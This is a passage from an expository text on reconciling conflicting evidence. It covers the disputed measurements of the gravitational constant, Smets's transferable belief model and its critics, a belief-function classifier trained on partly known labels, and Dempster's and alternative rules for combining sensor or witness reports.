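| BIPM 2014 and JILA 2018 | 6.67554 ± 0.00016 and 6.67260 ± 0.00025 | 0.00294 | 0.00030 | 9.9 |

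BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, and JILA is a research institute in Colorado. Their results disagree more than those of any other pair among the 120 possible, so choosing them exaggerates the problem, but chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 9.9 even among that many pairs. At least one of the two laboratories must have overlooked an error or badly underestimated one, unless something is wrong with the physics.

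### How CODATA handles the conflict

CODATA starts with a weighted average, 6.67430, in which measurements with smaller uncertainties count for more. It then divides each measurement's difference from the average by that measurement's uncertainty, which gives 7.75 for BIPM's 2014 result and −6.80 for JILA's. CODATA requires all of these figures to be between −2 and 2, so it multiplies all 16 uncertainties by 3.9, which reduces BIPM's figure to 1.99.

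Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor does not change the weights, so the average remains 6.67430, but its standard uncertainty rises from about 0.00004 to 0.00015. CODATA has in effect weakened all 16 statements until they are compatible, whereas a repair would delete some of them.

Deleting a measurement is sometimes the right decision. According to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024), CODATA left one suspicious value of G out of its average in 1998, and physicists later found a large systematic error in that measurement. No single measurement explains the disagreement today. In *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, Kumar (2026) finds that without BIPM's 2014 result, the average falls only to 6.67423 and the remaining 15 measurements still scatter about three times as much as their uncertainties allow.

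CODATA's method treats every laboratory as having underestimated its uncertainty by the same factor. This is unlikely to be literally true, and it penalises careful laboratories for the mistakes of others. An alternative is to add the same unknown error to each measurement. Kumar compared several such models and found that a common factor fits the data somewhat better, but points out that this does not show that the errors really work that way. Without knowing which laboratories are wrong, a common factor is a reasonable choice, as long as users of the recommended value don't take it as an explanation of what went wrong.

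### The 2026 result

The best way to find out what went wrong is to repeat one of the conflicting experiments. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat using BIPM's own instrument, which the team had moved to the United States. In a torsion balance, masses hang from a thin strip, and the pull of other nearby masses twists the strip. Schlamminger worried about unconsciously steering the result towards BIPM's earlier one. According to NIST, a colleague therefore subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses. Schlamminger opened the envelope containing that number during a conference talk in July 2024.

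Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the published result as 6.67387, with an uncertainty of 0.00038. This is about four combined standard uncertainties below BIPM's 2014 result, but only about one below CODATA's recommended value. The gap from BIPM's result may be more than four combined uncertainties, because any error from the instrument both experiments used would cancel out when their results are compared. The new measurement makes it more likely that BIPM's result is too high, but it does not show why. Adding the new result to CODATA's weighted average would lower the average by less than 0.00001, because the new result's uncertainty is so large.

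The NIST team measured G in four ways, using copper or sapphire masses and either letting the balance twist or holding it still with an electric force. NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical. Kumar is less satisfied because the four values, which range from 6.67264 to 6.67402, scatter nearly three times as much as their individual uncertainties allow. This is similar to the disagreement between laboratories.

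For both materials, the measured value of G was higher when the balance was free to twist. If one of the two methods had a calibration error, the difference should be a fixed percentage of the gravitational twisting force, which was more than twice as strong for copper as for sapphire. Kumar finds that the difference was instead about the same size for both, as if a small extra force were acting in one method. If this is right, researchers can use the contradiction to narrow their search for the error.

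Physicists have also checked other possible causes. CODATA's report mentions an investigation that found stray magnetic fields near the French experiments to be an unlikely explanation. Mohanta and Shikano (2026), in *Atmospheric Newtonian noise in torsion-balance measurements of the gravitational constant G*, calculate that the changing gravitational pull of the air around a laboratory is too weak to account for the scatter. NIST considers an overlooked experimental error the most likely explanation. If the disagreement instead reflects nature itself, that would "completely break physics", according to a physicist interviewed for Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*.

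The NIST team found one effect that earlier experiments had not taken into account. A little air always remains in the vacuum chamber, and it exerts a small force on the balance. Schlamminger told Refractor that it is too early to blame this for the disagreement, because somebody would first have to examine each of the earlier experiments.

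## Representing partial ignorance with probabilities or belief functions

An agent with two conflicting files on John's age may combine them into "John is 37 or 43" and still doubt that either file is right. If it is 70% confident that one of them is, its information is both imprecise and uncertain. A plain set can represent the two ages but not the 70% confidence. A probability function can represent both, but it has to divide the 70% between 37 and 43 even if the agent has no reason to prefer any particular division.

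Belief functions can represent both because they assign numbers to sets of answers. Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in 1976. Many people call everything that followed "Dempster–Shafer theory". In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) objects that this name covers several models, which use the same functions but differ in what the functions mean and how new information should change them. The transferable belief model is his own version.

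### Mass, belief and plausibility

In Smets's model, an agent divides one unit of belief among sets of possible worlds. The mass m(A) is the part that supports the actual world being in A, without supporting any smaller set within A.

Suppose a witness to a murder says that the killer is a man, and the agent considers the witness 70% reliable. The agent puts a mass of 0.7 on "man". The other 0.3 is not evidence for a woman, because an unreliable witness provides no information either way, so it goes to the whole frame. The agent can then calculate two numbers for any statement A:

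- Belief: bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty sets B that lie inside A.
- Plausibility: pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that share at least one world with A.

"The killer is a man" has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, and "the killer is a woman" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3. An agent that knows nothing puts all its mass on the whole frame, so every statement that could be true or false has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

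If male and female killers were equally probable beforehand, a probability calculation instead gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 as the probability that the killer is a man. Smets regards only the 0.7 as justified by the testimony. In his view, the extra 0.15 would matter only if somebody had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male. This is a reasonable position for a court, which wants to know what the testimony supports, but a detective deciding whom to question first has good reason to use statistics about killers as well.

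When the agent rules out some worlds, each mass moves to whatever remains of its set. If C is the set of worlds still possible, then

new m(D) = Σ m(B), over all sets B whose overlap with C is D.

For example, if the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, and Phil turns out to have an alibi, the 0.7 moves to Tom. This transfer, known as Dempster's rule of conditioning, gives the model its name. If the agent learned instead that the killer was a woman, both Phil and Tom would be ruled out, and the 0.7 would move to the empty set. Smets leaves it there as conflict mass, a measure of how badly the testimony fits the new fact. Shafer removes it and rescales the other masses to add up to 1.

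Smets argues for giving a belief of 0 under total ignorance. In the example, three pieces of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a sentence the agent has not read, and exactly one of the sentences is true. By symmetry, all three deserve the same belief, α. Smets adds that the agent has no more reason to believe "A or B" than C, so "A or B" also gets α. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and B, which is 2α, so α must be 0. A Bayesian would reject the added step, because "A or B" covers two of the three papers and so seems twice as probable as C.

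The same caution applies when an agent knows only part of someone else's opinion. Suppose John must be 37, 41 or 43, and a colleague reports a belief of 0.3 that he is 37 and 0.5 that he is 41 or 43. Smets's principle of minimal commitment, which is never to give a set more support than the evidence justifies, assigns the remaining 0.2 to the set of all three ages. If the agent treated the two figures as minimum probabilities and applied the principle of maximum entropy, each age would get 1/3, which hides that the colleague said nothing to separate 41 from 43.

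### Three soldiers and three posts

In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, Smets (1990) uses an example to show where his model differs from others. An army camp has three posts, P1, P2 and P3, and a guard at only one of them. An officer picks the guard at random from three soldiers. Soldier 1 always goes to P1 or P2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to P1. An attacker knows all this, but does not know whom the officer picked or how soldiers 1 and 2 choose among their posts.

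Each soldier contributes a mass of 1/3 to the set of posts he might occupy:

- m({P1}) = 1/3, from soldier 3
- m({P1, P2}) = 1/3, from soldier 1
- m({P1, P2, P3}) = 1/3, from soldier 2

Only soldier 3's set lies entirely inside {P1}, so the belief that the guard is at P1 is 1/3. All three sets include P1, so its plausibility is 1. No set lies inside {P2} or {P3}, so the belief for each is 0. Two sets include P2, so its plausibility is 2/3, and one includes P3, so its plausibility is 1/3.

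| The guard is at | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| P2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| P3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| P1 or P2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| P1 or P3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| P2 or P3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The mass of a set is easy to confuse with the belief in it. Dubois explains in *Uncertainty Theories* that the mass is the probability that the agent knows only that the answer lies in the set, not the probability that the answer lies in the set. Here, m({P1, P2}) is 1/3 because only soldier 1's habits leave exactly those two posts open. The belief that the guard is at P1 or P2 is 2/3, because soldier 3 would also be at one of them.

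### Three things the attacker might learn

Smets considers three pieces of new information, each by itself.

| New information | Masses afterwards | Belief in P1 |
|---|---|---|
| P2 is closed, and the soldiers knew this before choosing | 2/3 on {P1}, 1/3 on {P1, P3} | 2/3 |
| The attacker looks at P2 and sees nobody there | 2/3 on {P1}, 1/3 on {P1, P3} | 2/3 |
| The officer did not pick soldier 3 | 1/2 on {P1, P2}, 1/2 on all three posts | 0 |

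If P2 is closed, soldier 1 has to go to P1. This does not change how the officer chooses, so each soldier still has a 1/3 probability of being picked. If the officer did not pick soldier 3, the other two each have a probability of 1/2. A probabilist can accept both results.

Smets and a probabilist would disagree about what the attacker should believe after seeing that P2 is empty. Smets moves soldier 1's mass from {P1, P2} to {P1} and still gives each soldier 1/3. A probabilist would say that the empty post is also evidence about which soldier the officer picked. If each soldier chooses evenly among his posts, the probability that P2 is empty is 1/2 when soldier 1 is on duty, 2/3 when soldier 2 is, and 1 when soldier 3 is. Bayes' rule then changes the soldiers' probabilities to 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13, and the probability that the guard is at P1 is 3/13 + 2/13 + 6/13 = 11/13, or about 0.85.

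Smets does treat a closed post and an empty post differently when the difference affects the result. Suppose the soldiers write down their choices before the officer picks one of them, and soldier 2 has decided to avoid P3 if soldier 1 chooses P1. If P2 is closed, soldier 1 must have chosen P1. Soldier 2 must then also have chosen P1, so the attacker can be certain that the guard is there. If P2 is merely empty, soldier 1 may have written down P2 without being on duty. Soldier 2 could then still be at P3, and the belief in P1 stays at 2/3.

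### Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1983 to the assumption that information about the posts leaves the probabilities of the soldiers unchanged. Smets replies that the attacker has no probabilities for how the soldiers choose their posts, so there is no probability function over combinations of soldier and post for Bayes' rule to update. He accepts that Levi is right if such a function exists.

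Even without knowing how the soldiers choose, the attacker can see a problem with keeping a probability of 1/3 for each soldier. The probabilities could stay equal only if P2 were equally likely to be empty whoever was on duty. P2 is always empty when soldier 3 is on duty, so the other two would also have to avoid it. The belief of 2/3 in P1 can also be too high as a lower bound. If soldier 1 always goes to P2 and soldier 2 always goes to P3, then seeing P2 empty rules out soldier 1, and the probability that the guard is at P1 is only 1/2.

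Smets's later example, a broken circuit, has the same difficulty. An agent believes that the circuit probably came from factory B, whose products are less reliable than those of factory A. It then learns that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink, and a sensor reports that the broken one is not pink. Smets sees no reason to change the belief about the factory, because colour has nothing to do with failure. But learning that the circuit is not pink can only lower the probability that it came from B. If the agent was 80% confident in B and half of B's circuits were pink, its confidence should fall to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. An agent that does not know the proportion of pink circuits cannot tell how far to lower its confidence, but it knows not to raise it.

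### Keeping a set of probabilities

The attacker could instead keep every probability function that fits the known facts. In *Uncertainty measures*, Cuzzolin (2021) calls such a collection a credal set. Each statement has a lower and an upper probability, which are the smallest and largest values that any function in the set gives it. Before the attacker learns anything new, these equal the belief and plausibility of each statement about the soldiers. The probability that the guard is at P1, for example, is between 1/3 and 1.

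The numbers separate once the attacker sees that P2 is empty, because each function in the set has to follow Bayes' rule. The lower probability of A, given that B is true, is

lower(A and B) / [lower(A and B) + upper(B but not A)].

If A is "the guard is at P1" and B is "P2 is empty", this is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. The upper probability is still 1, so the range is 1/2 to 1, while Smets's belief and plausibility are 2/3 and 1. The wider range allows for the case in which soldier 1 always goes to P2. But such ranges are often too wide to be useful, as Pearl (1990) acknowledges in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, though he also criticises the narrower ones.

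### How the formalisms compare

Probability, possibility, sets of probabilities and belief functions have different rules for calculating confidence in "A or B".

| Formalism | Rule for "A or B" | Imprecision | Uncertainty | Vagueness | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | Only by dividing probability among the answers | Yes | No | No |
| Possibility | The larger of Π(A) and Π(B) | Yes | Yes, by degrees or a ranking | Yes, through membership degrees | Only if no world has to be fully possible |
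| Sets of probabilities | At least lower(A) + lower(B), if A and B exclude each other | Yes | Yes | No | Only as the absence of any function that fits |
| Belief functions | At least bel(A) + bel(B) − bel(A and B) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as conflict mass in Smets's version |

The words "at least" allow for imprecision. The beliefs in P1 and P2 add up to 1/3, but the belief in "P1 or P2" is 2/3. The difference is soldier 1's mass, which supports the pair without supporting either post separately. The "no" for vagueness under belief functions follows Smets, who assigns vagueness to fuzzy sets and possibility theory.

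Ordinary probability is the special case of belief functions in which each mass is on a single answer. Suppose the attacker learns that soldier 1 always goes to P2, soldier 2 to P3 and soldier 3 to P1. Each post then has a mass of 1/3, belief and plausibility are equal, and the "at least" rule becomes an exact sum. The attacker is still uncertain where the guard is, but the information about each soldier is now precise.

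Possibility theory is the special case in which the sets are nested, each containing the next smaller one. The soldiers' original sets are nested, since {P1} lies inside {P1, P2}, which lies inside {P1, P2, P3}, so the plausibilities of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 are degrees of possibility. The plausibility of "P2 or P3" is 2/3, the larger of the two posts' values, because any soldier who might go to P3 might also go to P2. Dubois and Prade show how to recover the masses by taking differences between successive degrees. Here the differences 1 − 2/3, 2/3 − 1/3 and 1/3 − 0 are each 1/3. If soldier 3 always went to P3 instead, the sets would not be nested. P1 and P3 would each have a plausibility of 2/3, but "P1 or P3" would have a plausibility of 1.

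Belief functions are in turn less general than sets of probabilities. Suppose an agent knows only that each of three rival answers has a probability of at most 1/2. A set of probabilities can express this, but Pearl points out that no belief function can. A belief function would have to give each answer a belief of 0 and each pair of answers a belief of 1/2. Each of the three pairs would then need a mass of 1/2, so the masses would add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

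*Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory* (Cuzzolin, 2018) treats these theories as complementary tools and recommends choosing among them to suit the problem. For the soldiers, the choice depends on whether the attacker wants guaranteed bounds on a probability or a summary of what the evidence supports.

### Measuring imprecision by itself

Masses also make it possible to measure imprecision separately from uncertainty. The measure, called nonspecificity, is

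N = Σ m(A) log₂|A|,

where |A| is the number of answers in A. A mass on a single answer adds nothing, because log₂ 1 is 0. The soldiers' original masses give

N = (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1.585) = 0.86 bits.

| What the attacker knows | Nonspecificity |
|---|---|
| Nothing except that there are three posts | 1.58 bits |
| The soldiers' habits | 0.86 bits |
| The habits, and that P2 is empty | 0.33 bits |
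| The habits, and that soldier 3 is not on duty | 1.29 bits |
| Exactly where each soldier would go, but not who is on duty | 0 bits |

In the last row, the measure is 0 although the attacker may be completely unsure which post has the guard, because none of that uncertainty comes from imprecise information about the soldiers. Ruling out soldier 3 raises the measure from 0.86 to 1.29 bits, because he was the only soldier whose post the attacker could predict. New information can therefore make the remaining information about the posts less precise.

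The measure, like precision, depends on the frame. If P3 had two huts and the attacker wanted to know which one held the guard, soldier 2's set would contain four answers and the total would be 1 bit instead of 0.86.

In *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, Smets lists an alternative to nonspecificity for measuring what masses convey. He designed this 1983 measure so that the information in separate pieces of evidence adds up when an agent combines them.

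### Is belief the probability of a proof?

Pearl reads a degree of belief as the probability that the evidence proves a statement. The 1/3 for P1 would then be the probability that the soldier on duty has habits that guarantee he is at P1. Pearl objects that people usually want the probability that a statement is true. An engineer with a faulty circuit wants to know how likely a component is to have failed, not how likely the evidence is to leave no other explanation. He accepts that the probability of a proof is sometimes useful, as when a builder asks how likely shortages are to force a change of design.

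Smets agrees that the belief in something equals the probability of knowing it before any new information arrives, but says the two change differently afterwards. If belief were the probability of knowing something, the belief in P1 after learning that P2 is empty should be the old belief in P1 divided by the old belief in "P1 or P3". Both are 1/3, so the attacker would become certain of P1, whereas Smets's rule gives P1 a belief of 2/3.

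That reply works against one version of the idea but not against Pearl's, which adds the new fact to the premises available for a proof. Once the attacker knows that P2 is empty, soldier 1's habits and soldier 3's habits each prove that the guard is at P1, which gives 2/3, as in Smets's model. Smets himself says that a suitable change to the logic recovers his rule. Pearl and Smets still disagree about whether belief needs any probability behind it. Smets wanted a model "totally unlinked to any underlying probability model", as Pearl quotes him in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*. Pearl replies that this removes the model's only link to experience.

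### The sandwich and the prisoners

Pearl also argues that belief functions violate a basic principle of reasoning. If an agent would have the same degree of belief in a statement whether it learned that B is true or that B is false, it should already have that degree of belief.

In his example, Mary has made a ham or turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin to decide. Paul's belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. His belief rises to 1/2 if he learns the filling, whether it is ham or turkey. He could therefore raise his belief by asking about the sandwich, although he knows that the answer makes no difference to his chances.

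Smets can reply that Paul should act on a betting probability derived from his masses, not on his belief. That probability is 1/2 before and after Paul hears about the filling, so he has no reason to pay for the information. But this reply does not work for another of Pearl's examples, the three prisoners. One of three prisoners, all equally likely to be chosen, will be executed. Prisoner 1 asks a jailer to name one of the other two who will be spared. Nobody knows how the jailer chooses if both will be spared. In Smets's model, prisoner 1's betting probability of being executed rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. With a set of probabilities, his probability of being executed can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the jailer chooses. This is a serious objection to using Dempster's rule when the new information comes from someone who chose what to reveal.

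Reasoning by cases can fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent has two rules, "if A, then B" with certainty 0.9 and "if not A, then B" with certainty 0.7. Belief in B should be at least 0.7 whether or not A is true. But if the agent treats the rules as separate pieces of evidence, each of which may fail, and doesn't know whether A is true, it can prove B only when both rules hold. Its belief in B is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Pearl concludes that belief functions are a poor way to store general rules but might be useful for summarising evidence.

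### Halpern and Fagin's two readings

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin distinguished two ways of reading a belief function in their paper "Two Views of Belief" (1992). One is as a generalised probability, which gives lower bounds where some probabilities are missing, as when the attacker knows the probability of each soldier but not of each post. The other is as a representation of evidence, which measures how strongly the available information supports each answer.

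Smets insists on the same separation and complains that authors often mix the two, especially by using Dempster's rule to update lower bounds. The empty post example supports his complaint, since Dempster's rule gives 2/3, which is not a safe lower bound for P1, while the set of probabilities gives 1/2, which is. Fagin and Halpern proposed an updating rule for the first reading that also gives 1/2. According to Pearl, its drawback is that applying it to one observation after another may not give the correct bounds for all of them together.

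The objection that belief functions give wrong bounds does not apply to Smets's interpretation, because he never offered them as bounds. Pearl's prisoners example is still a difficulty for this interpretation, because the problem there also affects the probabilities that the agent would act on.

### A classifier trained on partly known labels

Smets thought that practical problems would test the theories better than puzzles, which rarely settle anything. In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (Smets, 1999), he describes a doctor who classified 300 patients as having form A or form B of a disease. After researchers identified a form C, the doctor classified 200 new patients as A, B or C. The old A cases could be A or C, and the old B cases could be B or C. These labels are imprecise, but discarding them would waste 300 records.

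Thierry Denœux invented a classifier that can use such labels. To classify a new patient, it treats each old case as evidence for that case's set of labels. It puts more mass on the set when the old case more closely resembles the new patient, and puts the rest on the whole frame. It then combines the masses and chooses the label with the highest betting probability.

Yves De Smet tested the classifier on artificial data and compared it with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to which he gave the true labels. The first test had three groups, A, B and C. Half of the A cases had the label "A or B" and the other half "A or C", with similar pairs for the other groups, so no case had an exact label. In the second test, A and B cases had exact labels, but the C cases, which lay between them, were labelled "A or C" or "B or C". The third test had five groups, and he added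 each wrong group to a case's label with probability one half, so labels named three groups on average.

| Test, average of five runs | Belief functions, partial labels | Discriminant analysis, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, every label a pair | 92.2% correct | 93.2% correct |
| Three groups, only the middle group's labels partial | 92.6% | 95.4% |
| Five groups, three possible labels on average | 83.2% | 86.8% |

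Losing the exact labels lowered performance by only 1 to 4 percentage points, although discriminant analysis is the best possible method for data of this kind. Imprecise labels can therefore still be very informative. But De Smet did not give a probabilistic method the same partial labels, so the result does not show that belief functions use them better than probabilities would. Smets acknowledges that this comparison would be interesting, but says its outcome would depend heavily on the extra assumptions the probabilistic method needed. He also notes that the partial labels in these tests were never wrong. A doctor's old records would probably contain some errors.

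With exact labels, the results were mixed. In one artificial test that broke the assumptions of discriminant analysis, the belief-function classifier was right 73% of the time, compared with 51% for discriminant analysis. On six versions of three standard data sets, Smets judged it to be as good as three established classifiers. That is a little generous, since it came last on three of the six. On one of those three, a diabetes data set, it scored 93.5% while the others scored 97.3% to 99.1%.

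Smets says that if a probabilist's assumptions about the missing information are close to reality, the probabilistic solution is often optimal and belief functions are unnecessary. He expects belief functions to do better when the assumptions are wrong, and cites a missile-recognition study by Alain Appriou in which they were much more robust. He also says that thorough comparisons were still lacking and that researchers should organise benchmarks.

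Learning from sets of candidate labels has since become its own field, called partial-label learning. Its probabilistic methods would make a fairer comparison than discriminant analysis with the true labels. Belief functions are also more widely used now. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists applications in machine learning, reliability, risk analysis and combining information from several sources.

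## Combining reports from several sensors or witnesses

An agent can often combine two imprecise reports without any masses or probabilities. In an example from Smets, one source puts Alex's age between 41 and 49, and another puts it between 45 and 52. If both are right, Alex is between 45 and 49. Smets combines vague descriptions in the same way. "Not too old" and "about 50" each give every age a degree of possibility, and the agent keeps the smaller degree for each age.

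This is the right method for reports that are imprecise but certain. Suppose the agent instead treats the two ranges as noisy measurements centred on 45 and 48.5, and takes a weighted average as a metrologist would. With rectangular distributions and a coverage factor of 2, the result is 47 ± 3 years, or about 44 to 50. But one source has ruled out 50 and the other has ruled out 44, so the agent has lost information.

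The opposite mistake is to intersect ranges that are uncertain. If ten independent witnesses each give a range with a 95% chance of containing Alex's age, all ten ranges contain it only about 60% of the time. The rest of the time, the intersection is empty or wrong, and a wrong one can be misleadingly narrow.

### When no age fits both reports

Suppose the first range had been 41 to 44. The reports are then inconsistent, and the intersection gives no answer.

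An agent that believes at least one of the sources is right can take the union of the ranges and conclude that Alex is between 41 and 52. This is cautious, but always doing it would waste information. In the original example, the union is also 41 to 52, even though the sources agreed and together supported 45 to 49. To do better, the agent needs some idea of how reliable each source is.

A source can be unreliable in more than one way. In *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, Dubois considers a witness, John, who says that a president is between 60 and 70 years old but may have made this up without knowing the age. If the chance of that is 20%, the agent assigns a mass of 0.8 to the range and 0.2 to the whole frame, which is the set of all possible ages. If John knows the age but lies, the true age is outside the range he gives. If he lies 10% of the time when he knows,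 the masses become 0.72 on "60 to 70", 0.08 on the set of all other ages and 0.2 on the whole frame.

### Dempster's rule, step by step

Suppose a colleague says that Alex is between 41 and 49, and a neighbour says between 45 and 52. The agent considers the colleague 80% reliable and the neighbour 60% reliable, and treats their reliability as independent. From the colleague's report, the agent assigns 0.8 to "41 to 49" and 0.2 to all ages. From the neighbour's, it assigns 0.6 to "45 to 52" and 0.4 to all ages. Dempster's rule combines them as follows.

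1. Pair each set in the colleague's report with each set in the neighbour's, and multiply their masses.
2. Put each product on the overlap of the two sets.
3. Add up the products that land on the same set. Products of sets with no overlap go to the empty set, and their total is the conflict mass, K.
4. Remove K and divide the remaining masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again.

Smets stops after step 3 and keeps the conflict mass. The table shows the products for the original ranges and for the case where the colleague had said "41 to 44".

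| Who is reliable | Product | Ages left if the colleague said 41–49 | Ages left if the colleague said 41–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.48 | 45–49 | None |
| Only the colleague | 0.32 | 41–49 | 41–44 |
| Only the neighbour | 0.12 | 45–52 | 45–52 |
| Neither | 0.08 | All | All |

The original ranges do not conflict, and the agent has a belief of 0.48 that Alex is between 45 and 49. With the changed range, the conflict mass is 0.48, because the sources cannot both be reliable. Step 4 then amounts to learning that they are not both reliable. Dividing by 0.52 gives masses of 0.62 on "41 to 44", 0.23 on "45 to 52" and 0.15 on all ages. The agent still favours the colleague, but with less confidence than its initial 0.8, which seems sensible.

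### Zadeh's patient

Step 4 can also give a very strange result, as Zadeh pointed out in 1979. Two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The products are:

| | Concussion, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis, 0.99** | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| **Tumour, 0.01** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

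The conflict mass is 0.9999. Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the remaining 0.0001 to 1, so the agent becomes certain that the patient has a tumour, a diagnosis both doctors considered very unlikely.

This answer is defensible. The first doctor has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left. A Bayesian who treated the figures as independent evidence about three equally probable diseases would also multiply them and reach the same conclusion. On this view, the fault lies in the doctors' assigning zero to a disease. If each had moved 0.01 from their favoured diagnosis to the disease they excluded, the combined mass on a tumour would be about 0.005, with the rest split equally between meningitis and concussion.

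That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a rule whose result jumps from 0.5% to certainty after such a small change is dangerous to use without a warning. The normalised result contains no warning, because it is the same result that two doctors who were both certain of a tumour would have produced.

Smets's version does show the conflict, since the agent ends up with a mass of 0.0001 on a tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set. But Smets's formula for turning masses into betting probabilities divides by one minus the conflict mass, so an agent that went straight to a decision would again treat the tumour as certain. To avoid this, the agent has to ask why the doctors disagree before it decides.

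### An unreliable doctor

The simplest explanation is that at least one doctor is wrong. If the agent can estimate how often each doctor is reliable, it can discount their reports before combining them, by multiplying each mass by the doctor's reliability and moving the remainder to the whole frame. With a reliability of 90%, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on the set of all three diseases.

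Alternatively, the agent can assume only that at least one doctor is reliable and use the disjunctive rule. This rule is the same as Dempster's except that each product goes to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap. No mass goes to conflict, because the union of two nonempty sets is never empty. A third option, Ronald Yager's rule, moves the conflict mass to the whole frame, which treats it as ignorance.

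| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Dempster, after discounting each doctor by 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on all three diseases |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on pairs that include a tumour |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on all three diseases |

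Discounting and the disjunctive rule both support the conclusion most people would draw, that the patient probably has meningitis or concussion. Both turn a contradiction into imprecision, as in the repair of John's files. Discounting is better when the agent has a record of each source's past errors. It also works when the agent can only roughly estimate reliability, since even a 1% discount reduces the mass on a tumour from 1 to about 0.015. Yager's rule is safe but discards too much, because neither doctor gave any reason to treat a tumour as seriously as the other two diseases.

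### A missing answer

Perhaps the patient has a fourth disease that neither doctor considered. The frame then has to be widened to include "some other disease", and the doctors have to reconsider their reports and say which diseases their examinations could not have distinguished. Widening the frame alone would leave the conflict mass at 0.9999, because both doctors' masses are on named diseases.

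Smets describes a case where the agent knows what each source was unable to recognise. One sensor was trained to tell airplanes from helicopters, with no data on rockets. Another was trained to tell helicopters from rockets, with no data on airplanes. Both then observe the same object.

| | Airplane | Helicopter | Rocket | Undecided between its two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor | 0.6 | 0.1 | Never seen | 0.3 |
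| Second sensor | Never seen | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the agent assumes that each sensor has ruled out the type it never saw, only the helicopter remains, with a mass of 0.32 and a conflict mass of 0.68. Normalising then makes the helicopter certain, just as it makes the tumour certain in Zadeh's example.

A method by Janez avoids this by putting the 0.68 on "airplane or rocket", because each of these is a type that one of the sensors cannot recognise. If the agent divides every mass equally among the types it covers, the airplane gets 0.455, the rocket 0.355 and the helicopter 0.19. Smets finds this result natural. If the object were a helicopter, the first sensor should have recognised it, whereas the second may be reporting a helicopter only because it cannot recognise airplanes. The airplane's margin over the rocket is small, though, so the agent should preferably get a third report.

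### Reports about different things

Sources can also appear to conflict because they describe different objects. In another of Smets's examples, a machine has broken down and four sensors report on the fault. Two point to component 1, with masses of 0.7 and 0.8, and two point to component 2, with masses of 0.6 and 0.9. If only one component has failed, the conflict mass is 0.90. If both have failed and each pair of sensors reports on a different one, there is no conflict.

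Johan Schubert uses this to estimate how many events a set of reports is about. The agent tries different ways of grouping the sensors, calculates the conflict mass within each group and adds up the results. Putting only the fourth sensor in a separate group gives a total of 0.56, and pairing each sensor with one that disagrees with it gives more than 1.1. The best division into two groups therefore puts the sensors that agree together.

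The method needs a limit on the number of groups, because a sensor in a group by itself has nothing to conflict with. Four separate faults would therefore explain the four reports as well as two would. Schubert stops adding groups once the conflict falls to a tolerable level, but the agent should also consider how often two components fail at once.

### Sources that are not independent

Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. If they aren't, it can give too much mass to a conclusion they agree on. Suppose one doctor assigns a belief mass of 0.6 to a tumour and leaves 0.4 on the whole frame, and another independently does the same. The combined mass on a tumour is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. But if the second doctor copied the first doctor's notes, the second report adds no evidence and the mass should stay at 0.6. This is the same problem as the carpenter's worn ruler, where ten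 readings shared one error.

When independence is doubtful, *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* recommends allowing for any possible dependence and choosing the least specific combination among those with the least conflict. This gives 0.6 for the copied report but makes little difference for Zadeh's patient. The two doctors' masses overlap only in the 0.01 that each gives to a tumour, so the conflict mass would be at least 0.99 however their errors were related.

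Copied reports can also create conflict mass where there is no disagreement. Suppose two sensors give identical reports, with 0.5 on "occupied" and 0.5 on "free". Multiplying their masses assigns 0.5 to the empty set. In *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, Martin therefore objects that this mass "is not really a conflict", though most researchers treat it as one.

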